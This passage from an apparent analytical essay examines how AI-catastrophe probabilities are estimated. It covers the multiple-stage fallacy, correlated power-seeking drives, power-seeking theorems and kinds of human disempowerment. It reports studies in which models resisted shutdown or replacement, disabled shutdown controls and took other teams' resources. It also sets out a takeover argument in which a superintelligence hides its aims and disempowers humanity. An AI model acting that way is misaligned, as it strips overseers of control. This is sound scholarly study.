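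Kaufman did not think he had overlooked important alternatives either. He gave physically reviving a frozen person, rather than scanning and simulating the brain, a chance of less than 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. The other routes people had suggested seemed even less likely to him. He also rejected the hint that he was a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, had set a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

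He said middling probabilities are "something you have to intentionally handle". He gave the example of someone who assigns 50% to the country going to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Unless that person thinks the country would fight both or neither, comparing the parts with the whole shows that the figures are inconsistent, and someone else can use them to argue that war is more than 50% likely.

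Kaufman had made a version of this mistake. His first model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. After other people pointed this out, he built a second model, which he described in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. It left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed and removed most of the probability from "other". Leaving out near-certain steps is sensible because a small reluctance to give high probabilities distorts those steps the most relative to their real uncertainty. According to Kaufman, Yudkowsky still regarded the second model as a trick that used "unpacking", the description of an event by its components, to manipulate people's biases.

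The episode supports both men to some extent. A careful person who knew about the problem of dependence still badly overestimated the chance of failure at first, as Yudkowsky would predict. But other people could find the fault because the model was written out in steps they could check, unlike a single figure for the chance of revival.

Kaufman's evidence that the method works comes mostly from business. A conversion funnel is the series of steps by which visitors to a website become customers. People predict the overall rate by estimating each step and multiplying, and Kaufman says the results are imperfect but much better than estimating the rate in one go. Suppose that 30% of visitors look at a product, 20% of those put it in their basket, and 40% of those pay, so the true overall rate is 2.4%. A person with the one-fifth pull toward 50% would get 3.7% from the three steps and 11.9% from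 a single judgment, so splitting is far more accurate here, as Kaufman reports.

Funnels are an unusually favourable case, though. Most of their steps have low probabilities, so reluctance to give probabilities near 100% hardly matters. Companies can also count how many people complete each step, and the figures are conditional because they count only people who completed the previous one. Nobody can count how many advanced AI systems sought power after their developers failed to align them. If the true conditional probabilities in an AI argument are high, as pessimists believe, then success with funnels is little evidence of how well people would judge them.

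Skilled forecasters may do better without such counts. One comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large research project on forecasting world events, who recalled that its top forecasters used this method "all the time" and that nobody seemed to think it inaccurate. This is one person's recollection about people selected for their accuracy, but it suggests that the bias is not inevitable. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post whose author was 75% confident that its claims were largely correct, says however that the approach gives systematically low answers. Kaufman had asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, because two alleged failures can't show whether it helps on the whole.

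### A five-stage estimate of AI catastrophe

The dispute has continued over newer estimates of AI risk. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and reached a much lower figure in five stages. As Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, reports them, the review's probabilities amount to the following:

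- People build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training does not make them safe by default (30%).
- More sophisticated alignment methods also fail (30%).
- Humanity does not shut the systems down after a near miss (40%).
- The systems are able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The product is 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because he had made each stage conditional on the earlier ones. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs.

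Harms replied that the estimate makes all three of the errors Yudkowsky described. He objected in particular to taking an "outside view" of each step, which means choosing its probability from a general sense of uncertainty instead of working out what the world would be like by then. As an example, he split humanity's survival into a hundred yearly steps. A 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in some distant year, given survival until then, sounds reasonable, but over a century it implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. At 99.9% a year, the figure would be about 10%. Reluctance to go closer to 100% makes catastrophe look *more* likely here, because each step is a requirement for survival.

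But a pull toward 50% can't explain why the five-stage estimate is so low. If Bentham's Bulldog had moved every figure one fifth of the way toward 50%, his 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80% would have started as 100%, 25%, 25%, 37.5% and 87.5%. Those starting figures multiply to 2.1%, so undoing the bias would lower his estimate. The small product comes mainly from the three figures below 50%, and a pull toward 50% would have raised those. If they are too low, the cause must be something else, such as a mistaken view of how hard alignment is or a failure to consider what the earlier stages would reveal about the later ones.

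## How a common cause makes premises stand or fall together

We can infer a lot about later premises from earlier ones when they share a common cause, an underlying fact that makes them likely to be true or false together. A commenter on LessWrong gives an extreme example in which a jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one third, because the first bean settles the colour of the rest. Someone who multiplied one third by itself 100 times would wrongly get practically zero.

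The strongest argument for merging the drives is that they share a cause. On this view, self-preservation, resource acquisition and the other drives all follow from the fact that power helps with most goals. If that holds for advanced AI systems, they will probably have every drive, and if it doesn't, they may have none. A sceptic might doubt, for instance, that these systems will pursue goals consistently enough for power to be useful to them. This doubt applies to every drive, so someone who lowers the probabilities of four separate premises because of it, and then multiplies them, counts it four times instead of the one time they would with a single power premise.

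### A model with one underlying fact

Suppose that the common cause has a 60% chance of being present. Each of four drives is 95% likely if it is present and 32.5% likely if it is absent, and the drives are otherwise independent. Each drive then has the same 70% probability as in the earlier examples:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.57 + 0.13 = 0.70

The probability of all four drives is

0.6 × 0.95⁴ + 0.4 × 0.325⁴ = 0.489 + 0.004, or about 49%

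The 49% probability that all four drives appear is about twice the 24% that comes from multiplying four separate 70% figures. The chain rule also gives 49% if the estimator raises each later factor enough to account for the earlier drives. The first drive is 70% likely, the second is 83% likely given the first, the third is 90% likely given the first two, and the fourth is 93% likely given the first three. These probabilities rise because each drive that appears is evidence for the common cause, whose probability goes from 60% to 81% after the first drive, 93% after the second, and 97% after the third.

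Most of the doubt in this example is shared among the drives. Each drive has a 30% chance of being absent, and 27 of those 30 percentage points come from the chance that the common cause is missing. Only the other 3 are specific to that drive. Multiplying four 70% figures treats all 30 points as specific to each drive.

Merging the drives into one premise corrects the error only if the merged premise gets the right probability. Suppose someone replaces the four drives with "the systems will seek power", means all four by it, and gives it the same 70% probability as each drive. Their estimate goes from 25 points too low to 21 points too high. Using the 60% probability of the common cause would still make it 11 points too high, because a drive can be missing even when the common cause is present.

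The size of the correction depends on how strongly the common cause affects the drives. In each row of this table, the common cause has a 60% probability and each drive has a 70% probability.

| Each drive, with the common cause | Each drive, without it | All four drives | Fourth drive, given the other three | At least one drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 24% | 70% | 99% |
| 80% | 55% | 28% | 76% | 98% |
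| 95% | 32.5% | 49% | 93% | 92% |
| 100% | 25% | 60% | 99% | 87% |

In the second row, the common cause makes each drive 25 percentage points more likely, yet the probability of all four is only 28%. A common cause therefore makes the split estimate badly wrong only if it connects the drives strongly.

The last column falls as the connection gets stronger, because the drives also tend to be absent together. If any one drive is enough for catastrophe, a common cause lowers the estimate. On the mixed reading of Omohundro and Bostrom, catastrophe requires self-improvement and either self-protection or resource acquisition, and a common cause barely changes the estimate. With the figures in the third row, the chance of at least one of the two motives falls from 91% to 82%, but the chance of self-improvement given such a motive rises from 70% to 78%, so the chance of meeting both requirements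 stays at about 64%.

In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith recommends an alternative to simply listing correlated premises or merging them. He argues that a good version of an argument makes the factors behind the correlation separate premises and also covers the cases where those factors are absent. For the four drives, this means adding 60% × 81% for the futures with the common cause to 40% × 1% for the futures without it, which again gives 49%. Nobody has to judge how likely a fourth drive is given three others, and the 81% still reflects doubts about individual drives.

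### Why imagined steps change people's estimates too little

People who keep the drives separate could also reach 49% by raising the later factors. Yudkowsky suspected that people don't raise these factors far enough, even when they try. In *Multiple stage fallacy*, the Arbital version of his post, he suggests people don't realise how much they would have to revise their view of the world "if we were already that surprised".

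An experiment on ordinary forecasts supports him. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared the effects of learning a fact and merely supposing it. Sixty Princeton undergraduates estimated the chances that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group of 20 first watched the experimenter look up the result in another state, a second group only supposed that result, and a third heard nothing about any other state.

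The students' estimates averaged 51% with no information, 53% after supposing a result and 64% after learning it. The two-point difference between supposing a result and having no information could easily be due to chance. The students who learned a result were also more accurate. Those who supposed it did about as well as someone who answers 50% every time.

Suppose people estimating the four drives make the same 2/13 of the correct adjustment. Their factors would be 70%, 72%, 73% and 74%, and the product would be 27%. That is only slightly above the 24% they would get by ignoring the connection between the drives, even though they could sincerely describe every figure as conditional.

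Zhao and colleagues suggest that when people suppose something, such as that lions have turned up in their neighbourhood, they can't easily imagine what else they would believe if they thought it was true. In two of their experiments, students saw or supposed one half of a card and guessed the other half. Supposing made them less accurate both times, but it moved their answers further from 50% in one experiment and closer to 50% in the other. Only the election task clearly shows people adjusting too little. That task is the better match for AI risk because it concerns one-off events, but groups of 20 students guessing about a past election are weak evidence about people who have studied an argument in detail.

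In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares gives a reason for a large adjustment. If one or two surprising steps have already happened, he argues, some underlying force is probably making the later steps likely too. Forecasts can also fail in many ways, so if the first stages of one come true, the reasoning behind it was probably at least partly right.

Carlsmith agreed and tried to identify the common cause. His main candidates were that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general, that AI progress will be fast or concentrated in few hands, and that society is generally incompetent. He was less sure that every premise is connected. For example, the technical difficulty of alignment seemed to him largely unrelated to how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. Early arrival wouldn't make alignment harder, though it might be a reason to trust people who had predicted both early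 arrival and a hard alignment problem. An estimator may therefore have good reason to raise one later probability a lot and another only slightly.

### Correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

AronT, the LessWrong writer who was 75% confident that multi-stage estimates come out too low, thinks people make a bigger mistake in judging this kind of dependence than in overlooking alternative routes. To illustrate, AronT took the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave its six premises, converted them to log-odds (a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%), and calculated how each pair of premises correlated across the reviewers. Of the 15 pairs, 13 correlated positively. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, at least 13 would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

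AronT attributes the pattern to general beliefs that affect several answers at once. A reviewer who expects sudden jumps in many fields may think both that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will succeed in taking over. Another who thinks society gives in to strong incentives may expect people to build dangerous systems and also deploy them carelessly.

But AronT also says that readers should put almost no trust in the result, for several reasons:

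- The 15 correlations aren't independent of one another, so the 0.4% figure is wrong.
- The analysis leaves out one anonymous reviewer.
- Five of the six answers used for Soares are not his own. AronT worked them out from his three-premise version, dividing two 95% figures evenly among the steps they covered, although Soares had also given rough figures for all six premises.
- A small probability of seeing the data if there is no connection is different from a small probability that there is no connection.
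- AronT might not have published the analysis if it had come out the other way.

The answers AronT filled in for Soares are all above 97%, and one reviewer with such high answers tends to make every correlation more positive. A larger problem is that the correlations describe reviewers. They suggest that people who find one premise likely tend to find the others likely, but the premises might still be unconnected in the world, and each reviewer's conditional probabilities might still be accurate.

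Correlations of this kind matter to someone who can't decide which reviewer to believe. Suppose one reviewer gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 30% each. Their products are 81% and 9%, so a person who thinks either reviewer is equally likely to be right should estimate a 45% chance that both premises are true. Averaging the reviewers' answers first gives 60% for each premise, and multiplying those gives only 36%. The second method is wrong because it combines one reviewer's view of the first premise with the other reviewer's view of the second.

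### Deferring to a forecaster who keeps being right

AronT puts the most weight on a different argument. People often calculate a probability of AI catastrophe in response to someone whose estimate is much higher. If the first few steps then happen against their expectations, they have learned something about AI, but also that the other person's way of thinking works better than theirs. AronT compares them to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to do the same with Boeing, even if their separate model of Boeing has no obvious fault.

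The effect can be large. Suppose a sceptic gives each of four steps a 50% chance, a pessimist gives each 90%, and both treat the steps as independent. A third person thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimist is right and an 80% chance that the sceptic is. This person therefore gives the first step a 58% chance. If the first three steps happen, the chance that the pessimist is right rises to 59%, and the fourth step becomes 74% likely. The probability of all four steps is about 18%, whereas treating them as independent at 58% each would give 11%, and the sceptic's figures give 6%.

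This reasoning applies only to steps that the pessimist thought more likely than the sceptic did. If both expected people to build highly capable AI, its arrival is no reason to defer to the pessimist about whether it will seek power.

AronT supports the argument with a result about logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that a fairly simple program produces an endless list of statements, S₁, S₂ and so on, which could all be true together. If Pₙ stands for the reasoner's probabilities at stage *n*, then

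Pₙ(Sₙ₊₁ given S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) → 1 as *n* increases

If the reasoner assumes that everything on the list so far is correct, it becomes almost certain of the next statement once the list is long enough. This is true even if no statement on the list logically implies another, and even if the reasoner would otherwise have doubted the next one. The reasoner learns to trust the program without knowing why the program is right. However, the result concerns a list that grows without limit and gives no rate at which trust should build up, so an argument about AI with six premises may be far too short for it to matter.

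### Whether the drives occur together

An AI system could have one of these drives without the others even if power helps with most goals, because different kinds of power help in different circumstances. A trading system whose only goal is to make as much money as possible by the end of December has little reason to resist a shutdown in January, but good reason to gather capital and computing power before then. A system with a small, permanent task might protect its own operation but have no use for more resources.

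Training could also separate the drives. Developers can easily describe and test for resistance to shutdown, so they might remove it while missing subtler ways of gathering resources. For example, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) aims to make a small language model more willing to accept shutdown without changing its responses on other tasks.

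Studies of current AI models could show whether the drives tend to occur together, but many cover only one drive. *SurvAIval* (2026) compares 15 models on self-preservation alone. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses two studies of self-preservation, neither of which tests resource acquisition, and rates their evidence as weakly positive. No published study seems to report a correlation between resource acquisition and resistance to shutdown across AI models, though a few come close.

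*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios. An AI judge rated each response from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better behaviour. A general factor, the single combination of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible, explained 60.2% of the variance, so models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. Scores for avoiding power-seeking correlated with this factor at 0.737, while scores on self-preservation correlated at −0.113, the only negative correlation among the 37 behaviours.

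Petrova and Burden's scoring rules imply that the negative correlation means models that behave better elsewhere do slightly worse on self-preservation. In one scenario, for example, a model earns a 5 for supporting its own kill switch and a 1 for arguing against it. Petrova and Burden interpret the correlation the other way, as meaning that models with better overall scores show less self-preservation. The link is very weak in either direction, since the general factor accounts for about 1% of the variation in self-preservation scores, compared with about 54% for power-seeking scores.

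This is only modest evidence against a strong common cause. With 24 models, sampling error alone could put the true figure for self-preservation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Two behaviours can also correlate for reasons unrelated to the general factor. Given the published figures, the correlation between power-seeking and self-preservation could be as high as 0.59. It can't be below −0.21, because the pair is not among the five lowest correlations that Petrova and Burden list. A model's opinion of a kill switch may also be a poor guide to what it would do about one.

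Tests of models' behavior suggest more of a connection. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. Some shortcuts took resources, such as another team's cloud credits. Others disabled the controls that were about to shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and their rate was higher than the average for the other eight models on every task. The models most inclined to take resources thus also seem most inclined to block shutdown.

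Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also varied whether the shortcut was useful. Models took a permitted shortcut in about 8% of runs when it was useful and about 0.5% when it was not. This fits the idea that usefulness is a common cause of these behaviours. But the two models that stand out came from one company, and their behaviour could reflect a shared habit of breaking rules to finish a job. A review of the records found that the shortcut served the assigned task in 83 of the 86 cases, so even the models that blocked shutdown were mostly not protecting themselves for their own sake.

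A fine-tuning experiment provides evidence that the character developers train into a model is another common cause. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained versions of the same models on different written principles. One set described a virtuous agent with dignity and projects of its own, and another described an agent subordinate to humans. They asked the models whether they endorsed 779 statements in 13 categories, including wanting power, wealth, greater capabilities and freedom from monitoring. The "virtuous" models endorsed significantly more of the risky positions than the "subordinate" ones. In simulated workplaces, the more heavily trained "virtuous" models also resisted more in almost every category tested, such as when the organisation planned to replace them or reduce their access to tools.

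Because Del Pinal and colleagues changed the training themselves, their result is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across existing models would be. But the training may have affected several tendencies separately, since the principles for the virtuous agent mention autonomy and self-worth, and those for the subordinate agent mention obedience. If character does connect the drives, developers could weaken all of them at once by training for a different character. The probability that a system has every drive would then depend much more on how developers train it than on how useful power is for most goals.

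## Which separate claims the power premise contains

A common cause can justify merging the drives, but the power premise also combines claims of very different strength. "AI systems will seek power" could mean that power would be useful to them, that they will try to get some, or that they will try to get so much that humanity loses control of its future. Someone who gives the premise a single probability may have good evidence only for the weakest claim.

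### Three claims of rising strength

Thorstad develops this objection most fully. Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence infers what agents will pursue from what would be useful to them. Thorstad separates the two halves of this inference and adds a stronger claim. Applied to power, the three claims are:

- Usefulness: having power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
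- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses the example of money to show the gaps between these claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. To show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, one has to show that nothing else they value would hold them back.

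In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that even an agent without scruples may have reason not to pursue something useful. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on its costs, risks and alternatives, as well as its usefulness. Some people reply that a superintelligent system could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs already assumes something about the agent's goals.

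Writers sometimes go in one sentence from saying that power would be useful to an AI to saying that the AI would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so AI with such goals will try to do it. A single probability for this step has to cover both how useful disempowerment would be and whether the systems would pursue it despite its drawbacks.

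Even the usefulness claim takes some argument. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One could say that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about, but philosophers disagree about this. Few critics direct most of their doubt at this claim, though, and researchers have come closer to proving it than any of the others.

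### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known formal result. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, taken over many possible goals:

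POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onward under the reward function R. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

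In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down. Shutdown is a single state it can never leave. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and must leave the other each time it enters. Suppose each state has an independent random reward, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The power of the shutdown state is then 1/2, the average of one random reward. In the right room it is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. In the left room it is 7/12, or about 0.58, for a very patient agent that starts in the state where it can stay.

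The theorem compares options by the futures they leave open. Suppose the futures available after going right include a copy of those available after going left, with only the names of the states changed. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour going right as going left. Shutdown offers only one future, so a similar result implies that most reward functions favour avoiding it.

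With the random rewards above, going right maximises an agent's long-run average reward in about 47% of cases, going left in 29%, and shutting down in 24%. An agent that maximises this reward therefore avoids shutdown in about three-quarters of cases, although nobody gave it a goal of survival.

This result supports the usefulness claim and, for agents that choose optimally, a limited form of the pursuit claim. Thorstad argues that it doesn't support catastrophic pursuit. He reads it as evidence that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist being switched off. That would answer someone who thinks a switch makes such agents safe, but only by assuming that the agents have such goals, which is the point in dispute. Thorstad calls this "premise shifting". Someone who raises the probability of the whole power premise because of the theorem makes the same mistake, by counting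 evidence for one claim as evidence for a stronger one.

The charge is fair but incomplete, and Turner and colleagues partly concede it. They only conjecture that patient, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. But shutdown avoidance is still relevant to catastrophic pursuit. If people are likely to switch a system off, and it can prevent this only by taking control from them, then its reason to avoid shutdown is also a reason to disempower them. The theorem doesn't show how often both conditions hold.

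Thorstad also questions whether counting states can predict behaviour at all. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states with the same kind of random rewards, entering it is the agent's best choice in about 76% of cases, compared with only 24% for shutdown. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, developers could apparently make dangerous systems harmless by offering them a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, then counting states predicts its choices poorly, and the original argument about shutdown is weaker too.

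Dreamland raises the same difficulty as the lists of drives. The calculation above gives every state its own random reward, so its result changes when someone describes one outcome as ten states, whereas a consistent set of probabilities would stay the same. Anyone who uses the calculation to predict behaviour therefore has to defend the way the model divides the world into states.

Thorstad's last objection is that training doesn't choose among the rearranged rewards at random. Most ways of rearranging a person's values would make that person willing to rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street. That doesn't mean a decent person nearly became a robber, because upbringing doesn't instill values at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful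 power-seeking.

Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorem from perfectly optimal agents to many other decision-makers, provided that people can redirect them toward different outcomes by changing their settings. This weakens the objection that the theorem doesn't apply to real AI systems because they are never optimal. It doesn't show which settings training will produce, or how far the resulting systems would go to gain power.

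### Whether agents with random goals would choose power

Gallow tests the pursuit claim by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about the details of her own actions. Gallow assumes that no possible history of the world is more likely to please her than any other, and that her liking for one history reveals nothing about her liking for another. Any two complete plans with different expected consequences are then equally likely to be the better one by her standards, even if only one of them includes gathering resources.

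Gallow nevertheless finds three biases, or kinds of choice that Sia is more likely to make than pure chance would suggest. She tends to prefer plans that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. Gallow therefore finds preserving desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject even that item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

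One of Gallow's examples shows how the bias toward later choices works. Each day, Sia may take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she is 90% likely to wait on the first day. This explains how power could be a common means even though no complete plan has an advantage over another. If most good plans begin with gathering resources, most agents will begin that way.

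But keeping options open is different from surviving, and even more different from eliminating humans. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with safety, so the bias toward later choices makes her likely to risk her life. Gallow also notes that a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents force her to make more decisions. And a plan to exterminate humanity might leave a lot to chance, because she can't be sure how people would respond.

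The roulette result depends heavily on the assumption that how much Sia likes one history reveals nothing about how much Sia likes similar ones. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values histories by the number of paperclips in them, whether or not it played roulette. It can make more paperclips if it stays alive. Goals that people train into an AI system will probably have some structure of this kind, which makes Gallow's results a poor forecast of what such a system would do and also weakens any argument *for* power-seeking that treats goals as random.

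The biases are also small in absolute terms. A person asked for a number between one and one billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say either. Gallow says Sia could similarly be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to do either.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney aims to partly defend one premise of the argument and doesn't claim that the conclusion follows. He treats power as the ability to influence which outcomes happen and how likely each one is. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every set of probabilities for outcomes that the other does, plus some others. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more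 powerful position. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Gallow warned that the usefulness of power is trivial if "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, since even free birthday candles are useful in that sense. Tarsney admits that these two results are elementary, but argues that they still matter. An agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept at least some risk to reach it. The results also apply to particular drives, such as self-preservation. By doing nothing, a surviving agent can usually achieve whatever its destruction would have achieved, so survival rarely narrows the range of outcomes it can achieve and usually widens it.

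Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of options by power can predict how random agents will resolve them all. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, because it guarantees a good result while the second gives only a 92% chance of one. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, because it gives a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. No measure of power that ranks one option above the other would predict both choices.

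This problem shrinks when an agent has a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because nothing else could serve its goals better, whatever they are. Tarsney shows that *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents would be tempted by it unless they already expected very good results or the attempt would require them to sacrifice too much. But if future AI systems live among many strong rivals, as people do today, we may be able to predict little about their behavior from the fact that power is useful. How likely they are to seek power therefore depends on the world they enter as well as on their goals.

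Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a good argument for taking precautions, but someone who multiplies that 50% by other probabilities still needs to know how much power-seeking the estimate refers to.

### How far AI systems would go

The usual informal argument for catastrophic pursuit begins with misalignment. If developers fail to give AI systems the goals they intended, the systems may value things that conflict with human control. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly dangerous. Catastrophic pursuit requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or that values some other goal so strongly that achieving it would outweigh that harm.

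Thorstad doubts that current evidence points to anything so extreme. In one example of that evidence, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad says such cases come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

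This is weak evidence, since a system can explain a rule and still break it. In the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, for example, models sometimes took shortcuts that broke rules they could presumably have explained. But those shortcuts were minor and give little support to the view that more capable systems would take over the world. Neither kind of evidence directly tests how much power a system would seek if it could get a great deal.

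Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about degree by comparing AI systems to countries. A state that seeks power need not destroy every competitor, because it may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. AI systems could likewise want power, but not strongly enough to destroy humanity for it.

*Instrumental Convergence*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues directly for the strongest claim. Humans who can build one superintelligence can build another, which might compete with the first. The first therefore has reason to prevent rival projects, and then either to permanently remove humanity's ability to build rivals or to gain such an advantage that no later system could even slightly inconvenience it. Until it is secure, it has reason to hide what it is doing.

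This reasoning explains why a system might want to disempower humanity and not merely gather useful resources. It works best for a system whose goals are so open-ended that even a slight inconvenience matters. A system advising on one stock trade within the next minute has little reason to worry about a rival that someone may build in ten years. The probability that AI systems will have open-ended goals is therefore separate from the probability that power would help them.

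### How the meaning of "power" changes

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* people. When a researcher cures cancer, the researcher gains wealth and patients gain better health, so both gain power to do more. Power over someone, by contrast, lets one party control what another does.

A simple argument for disempowerment is flawed because it mixes two kinds of power. Its premises are that AI systems will gain power and that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and it concludes that humans will lose power. The case for AI systems seeking power concerns their ability to achieve things, whereas the idea that one party gains what another loses fits illegitimate power over people. The conclusion doesn't follow unless something connects the two. Tarsney gives an example where nothing does. Several friends are ordering a pizza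 together, and each would happily go along with anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the order without anyone having lost power.

Bales then separates three kinds of human disempowerment, each of which needs somewhat different conditions.

| Kind of disempowerment | What it involves | What would make it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people | The systems want human labour or fear human interference, and force works better than trade |
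| Incapacitation | People lose the ability to build good lives for themselves | Systems with open-ended goals take the resources people need, or suppress even minor interference |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation | Systems with large, long-term goals take control of most resources |

Bales argues that AI systems would probably seek power over people only if their capabilities fell within a certain range. Weak systems couldn't control humans, while extremely strong ones might not benefit from human labour or be threatened by human anger. Even systems within the range might prefer to trade, because people would fight back and could use other AI systems to help them. But a very strong system could still ruin people's lives without trying to control them, by taking the resources they depend on.

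Disenfranchisement can happen even if people live well. Bales imagines AI systems building a civilisation across the galaxy while humans keep most of the Earth's resources and continue to govern themselves. Humanity would have no say in most of what happens, but many people would consider this far less terrible than losing the means to live. An estimator might picture this outcome when giving disempowerment a high probability, then picture mass deprivation when giving a high probability that disempowerment is catastrophic. The resulting estimate will overstate the risk because the two probabilities describe different events, even if each is reasonable on its own.

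Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether AI would radically disempower humanity, including that some systems will have open-ended goals, that these systems will greatly outnumber or outperform people in relevant ways, and that force will work better than cooperation. Bales says all ten together wouldn't guarantee disempowerment, but also that it doesn't require all ten. Multiplying their probabilities would therefore give too low an estimate of the risk. Bales thinks the case is fairly strong if one grants the assumptions of writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

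The power premise would still be ambiguous if it were split back into separate drives. "AI systems will acquire resources" can also mean that resources would be useful to them, that they will try to get some, or that they will take everything people need. The word "power" makes these differences easier to overlook because it covers both the electricity a chess robot needs and permanent rule over humanity.

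### Doubts that move to another premise

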